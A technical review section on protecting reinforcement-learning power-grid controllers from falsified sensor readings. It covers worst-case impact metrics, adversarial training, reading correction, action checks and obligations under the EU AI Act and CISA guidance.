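### Worst undetected impact

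Urbina and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this problem. They assume an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold and always stays undetected. Against such an attacker every detector has a detection rate of zero, so detection rates cannot show which one is better. What still differs is how much harm the attacker can do. For each threshold, they therefore plot two quantities:

- the average time between false alarms on unaltered data, where longer is better
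- the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, where smaller is better.

One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. This comparison uses the time between false alarms rather than a false-alarm rate because a rate of 0.1% could mean one false alarm a day or one a minute, depending on how often the detector makes a decision.

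The measure was tested on a small water-treatment plant built for research. In one tank, the controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an error of 0.3 metres causes a spill. The test used 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. With a stateless detector, the water could overflow unless the threshold was set so low that false alarms became very frequent. A CUSUM detector prevented the overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes, which would still be more than eight a day. An ordinary detection rate would not have shown the difference between the two detectors.

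A better model of the process also gave defenders more time. In another part of the plant, an undetected attack could make the water dangerously acidic in less than three minutes if the detector used a linear model, but took more than five if it used the most detailed nonlinear model. Urbina and colleagues also found that CUSUM worked better than stateless detectors on the water utility's recordings and in simulations of grid frequency, although most of the earlier studies they reviewed had used the stateless kind.

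These results favour stateful detectors because the attacks lasted for many time steps. The harm from a single false reading depends on the largest error a detector allows in one step. A grid defender should therefore calculate the worst impact separately for perturbations lasting one step, three steps and a month. Deviation per unit of time is also a poor measure of harm, because a few megawatts can matter on a hot afternoon but not at night. Urbina and colleagues let designers choose a different measure of impact, such as the highest line loading or the energy not delivered to customers.

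Recordings from a working grid give the best estimate of the time between false alarms, but nobody can attack a working grid to measure the damage. Simulations allow any attack, but their noise is too regular to predict how often a real detector would raise a false alarm. A utility could combine the two by setting the threshold on a year of its own data and then simulating the most damaging perturbation that this threshold would miss.

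## Protection that does not depend on an alarm

A single-step perturbation can end, and the controller can act on it, before any detector raises an alarm. A utility can still limit the harm by making the controller harder to mislead, correcting suspect readings before the controller uses them, or checking the controller's actions before they take effect. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) found in simulations of a small self-contained grid that subtle changes to sensor readings are harder for operators to detect than large ones, so these measures can also help when a perturbation is small.

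### Training against an adversary

In *adversarial training*, a controller practises under attack. The goal is the policy that earns the most against the adversary that harms it most:

max over θ of min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′)

θ stands for the controller's settings, θ′ for the adversary's, and J for the total reward. In principle, engineers could solve this by training the controller and the adversary in turn. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that alternating training converges slowly and does not make the controller more robust, so they kept the adversary fixed. They first trained the former competition winner for 100 rounds without an adversary, then for another 100 while a previously trained adversary disconnected lines. Training from random settings was difficult, and starting from a trained controller helped greatly.

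The table gives the average number of time steps before a blackout on the 36-substation grid. The maximum is 864 steps, or three days. These are separate runs from the ones described earlier, so the first row differs slightly.

| Adversary during training | No attack | Random line | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
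| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

After training against the learned adversary, the controller survived its attacks for almost 28 hours, up from about four. The controller also did better without an attack and completed all ten test scenarios. Extra training alone does not explain this, because the controllers that practised against random disconnections had the same number of additional rounds but improved much less.

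Still, even with the best controller, the grid usually blacked out within three days of repeated attacks. That controller had also practised against the learned adversary, and a new adversary trained on the improved controller might do more damage. The adversary attacked by disconnecting lines, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about false readings. A controller that has learned to keep more spare capacity would probably tolerate some wrong actions too, but Pan and colleagues did not test this.

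Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, falsified the voltage readings their controller receives. The controller adjusts solar inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour on a simulated local network with 123 nodes. It has to keep every voltage within 5% of nominal, and the perturbations could change a reading by up to 10% of nominal.

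Training lasted 9,000 simulated days. For the first 1,000, the controller received only true readings, because strong perturbations at the start can make training unstable. After that, the training program perturbed the data with probability one half, so the controller also continued to train on true readings.

The perturbation is applied when the controller learns the value of an action. In the earlier example of splitting a substation, the next state was worth 40 and the action 43. If a perturbed version of that state is worth only 36, the controller moves its estimate of the action's value towards 39.2. The controller therefore learns to place less value on actions that lead to situations in which false readings look harmful.

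Chung and Zhang trained one controller against perturbations that use a single gradient calculation and another against perturbations that repeat the calculation 20 times. They then tested each for 50 days. A violation is one node outside the voltage limits for one hour.

| Training | Reward with true readings | Single calculation: reward and violations | Repeated calculation: reward and violations |
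|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 and 3,000 | −19.96 and 5,437 |
| Against a single calculation | −6.88 | −9.43 and 0 | −10.35 and 257 |
| Against a repeated calculation | −6.73 | −9.16 and 0 | −8.49 and 0 |

Training against the repeated calculation prevented every violation in both tests. But the ordinary controller had 650 violations even with true readings, so some of the improvement may come from better training in general. The tests also used perturbations of the same maximum size as those in training, and did not compare brief with sustained ones.

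The method needs more computing, and Chung and Zhang warn that it may slow learning slightly, although the ordinary controller learned most slowly in their experiment. Another drawback is equipment wear from device changes. The controller trained against the repeated calculation made 8.7 changes an hour when it faced the other kind of perturbation, about 40% more than against the kind it had trained on.

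Broda-Milian and colleagues found a larger drawback in their battery controller. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the harm from the type of adversary used in training and reduced the harm from every other attack they tried. But the trained controller used more energy than the ordinary one when the readings were true and under the milder attacks, so they do not generally recommend the method for this task. They suggest it could make sense for a large storage facility, where a failure could affect the whole grid.

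The controller may have performed poorly under normal conditions because the training adversary could change the electricity price by about half its range, making the controller too cautious. A utility could instead train with errors just small enough to pass its range and rate checks, since those checks should already stop anything larger.

### Fixed levels instead of continuous control

The choice of available actions can also make a controller harder to mislead. Under a tightly limited attack, a battery controller with 20 fixed charging levels lost much less than one that could choose any rate, but the two had learned by different methods. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore trained a third controller that could choose any rate but learned by the same method as the fixed-level controller.

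The attack raised the energy-use score by 0.025 for the controller with fixed levels and by 0.104 and 0.085 for the two continuous ones. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the type of action, not the learning method. The comparison is imperfect because the third controller needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward. Fixed levels gave little protection against abrupt changes in consumption, for which the score rose by 0.142 with fixed levels and by 0.156 and 0.123 without them. In normal operation, fixed levels barely reduced performance.

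A controller with fixed output levels changes its output only when another level appears better, while a continuous controller can respond to every small change in its input. Suppose the best charging rate appears to be 42% of full power, and a false reading raises that estimate to 44%. If the levels are ten percentage points apart, a fixed-level controller chooses 40% both times. A slightly larger error could move its choice to 50%, so fixed levels make changes less frequent but can make each one larger.

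On a grid, this would probably help most with generators and batteries, where neighbouring levels have similar effects. It would not help with line switching, which already consists of separate choices.

### Correcting readings within seconds

Another approach leaves the controller unchanged and corrects the data it receives. Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, tested this on a controller that cuts off some demand after a fault so that the voltage can recover. In their simulated 39-node grid, the voltage must return to 95% of nominal within four seconds, which leaves no time for an operator to respond to an alarm.

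The controller's input contains several recent observations. The defence selects the earlier observation whose values are furthest from those of the newest. One version overwrites the newest observation with the selected one, and another swaps the two. The reasoning is that unaltered observations taken fractions of a second apart are nearly the same, so an older one is a reasonable substitute. If the newest is false, the one furthest from it is probably more accurate.

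For example, suppose the last three voltages were 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 of nominal, and a false reading of 0.98 makes the grid appear to have recovered. The defence replaces it with 0.90, and the controller continues to cut demand. If the newest reading is instead an accurate 0.93, the defence still replaces it with 0.90, and the controller may cut slightly more demand than necessary.

When there was no attack, the defence worsened the reward by only about 5%, and the voltage was below the required recovery curve 0.7% of the time, the same as without the defence. Five attacks designed to prevent recovery raised this share to 35% on average without the defence. Overwriting the newest observation reduced it to 9%, and swapping reduced it to 13%. Swapping worked better against the attack that lowered the reward most, reducing the share from 39% to 3%, compared with 16% for overwriting.

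The defence needs true observations to fall back on, so it suits brief perturbations better than sustained ones. Wan and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew about the defence would still be less effective, but they did not test this.

Older readings are also much worse substitutes for current ones when observations are five minutes apart. Suppose a filter gives the controller the median of the last three readings. If a line with a 100-megawatt limit shows 105, 106 and then a false 94, the filter passes on 105 and the controller still detects the overload. But if a real fault raises the flow and the readings are 93, 94 and 106, the filter passes on 94 and hides a real overload for one time step, just as the false reading did in the opening example. A separate estimate of the current flow would avoid this delay.

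### Checking the action

A check on the action can prevent harm even if nobody knows that a reading was false. The most thorough check simulates the proposed action before it is carried out, but the simulation has to start from independent data. Suppose the controller proposes disconnecting one of the two parallel lines in the earlier N-1 example. If the simulation uses the false readings, it predicts 96 megawatts on the remaining line, just within the limit, and the check allows the action. With data from separate meters, it predicts 112 megawatts, which is over the limit, and the check blocks the action.

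The check should also cover doing nothing, because when a false reading hides an overload, there may be no proposed action for the check to reject. If separate meters are not available, the simulation could start from a forecast made at the previous time step. A perturbation confined to the current step cannot have affected that forecast, but a month-long one would have.

A limit on how much the controller may change in one time step contains the harm without any judgement about the data. If the limit is m, a perturbation of K steps can cause a total change of at most

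K × m

Limiting changes in a generator's output to 20 megawatts per time step also limits the effect of one false observation to that amount. But over the six hours that CUSUM might need to detect a small error, the limit would allow a total change of 1,440 megawatts, so a utility would need a second limit on the total change over several hours. The limit also slows correct actions. If an overload calls for a 100-megawatt change, the controller needs five time steps, and a 15-minute emergency rating would expire before it finished.

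Actions that are hard to reverse justify more caution. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. It recommends using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the system's state to decide when a person must intervene.

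On a grid, the system might make small changes in generation automatically but need an operator's approval to disconnect a line. If no operator is available, it could wait for a second observation and act only if that observation supports the same action. This would stop many bad actions caused by single-step perturbations, but it would delay good actions by five minutes and would not help against longer perturbations.

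A utility also needs something to replace the controller when its actions keep failing these checks. CISA advises setting thresholds for returning to a system without AI and planning how to bypass or replace the AI. Conventional control can be a good fallback, since it lost much less performance than learned control in Chen and colleagues' voltage tests.

Switching the learned controller off without replacing it is riskier. In Krame Kadurha and colleagues' practice runs, a controller that never acted completed only a fifth of the weeks. Relays and automatic load shedding would still work, but they are a last resort. The fallback should therefore be a controller that the utility has tested under stress, preferably with its own source of measurements. Operators also need regular practice without the AI, since CISA points out that relying on it heavily can erode their manual skills.

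### The price of stricter checks

A utility could make these checks stricter at critical moments, which it might identify by the action gap or by how close the grid is to its limits. But a false alarm also does the most harm at those moments, because it can hold back an urgently needed action.

For the earlier detector and its 12-megawatt error, raising the false-alarm rate in critical time steps from 0.1% to 1% catches 29 more of every 100 false readings. If a bad action in a critical time step leaves 1,000 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, the higher rate prevents an average of 290 megawatt-hours of unserved demand per false reading. If 5% of time steps are critical, it also adds about 47 false alarms a year. The cautious assumption is that each of these delays a necessary action.

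| False readings at critical moments | Demand saved per year | Demand lost to false alarms if each delay costs 100 megawatt-hours | Demand lost if each delay costs 5 megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 3,480 | 4,720 | 236 |
| One a year | 290 | 4,730 | 236 |

If a false alarm costs 100 megawatt-hours, the stricter setting does more harm than good even with an attack every month. If it costs five, the setting is worthwhile even with one attack a year, though only just. In general, stricter checks pay off if

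p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × D

where p is the probability that a reading at a critical moment is false, d is the increase in the detection rate and f the increase in the false-alarm rate. H is the cost of a bad action, and D is the cost of delaying a good one.

High stakes alone therefore do not justify stricter checks, because the comparison comes out the same if H and D both increase tenfold. Attackers may prefer critical moments, which raises p and favours stricter checks. But a delay that does almost no harm on a quiet night may cause an overload on a stressed grid, so D could rise faster than H. If the standard deviation of the residuals also doubles under strain, as in the earlier example, and the utility adjusts its thresholds to match, the stricter setting catches only about 15 more false readings in every hundred. With one attack a year, it would then save about 148 megawatt-hours,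 less than the 236 it would lose even if each delay did little harm.

The response to an alarm matters as much as its threshold. A sensitive alarm could trigger an automatic comparison with a second meter, which takes seconds and rarely delays anything. Blocking an action should require stronger evidence, such as an overload predicted by a simulation that uses independent data.

### What the law and official guidance require

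These measures could help a utility or its supplier comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act. According to the official summary on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. They should tolerate errors and faults, and need protection against attacks, including adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err). Where appropriate, this protection includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks, so a detector alone may not be enough. Backup and fail-safe plans are also ways to achieve robustness under the article.

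These obligations do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety law. The National Law Review confirms that critical infrastructure falls under Annex III, for which the original date was 2 August 2026.

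Annex III classes AI used in electricity supply as high-risk when it serves as a safety component, so not every grid controller will be high-risk. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for efficiency or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A controller sold to cut redispatch costs might therefore still qualify if its failure could cause a dangerous blackout. Programs that only advise operators are harder to classify.

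Under the amendment, the Act will generally cover a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Whether it covers an existing learned controller could therefore depend on whether retraining counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant design change. A high-risk system that meets certain requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, automatically satisfies Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. It must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

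*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 does not specify the size or duration of the perturbations a controller must withstand, which is an obvious difficulty for a grid operator. Technical standards could fill this gap, but the amending regulation cites their delay as one reason for the postponement.

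CISA's guidance is voluntary but more specific about operation. It recommends limiting how much AI actively controls physical equipment without a person in the loop, and testing systems away from live equipment first. It also recommends that operators log the AI's inputs and outputs, and know how often its alarms are false compared with how often real problems occur.

The guidance leaves the numerical thresholds to each operator. It also does not settle how many decisions a person should approve. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and a person who had to approve all of them would have little time to examine the few that are hard to reverse.
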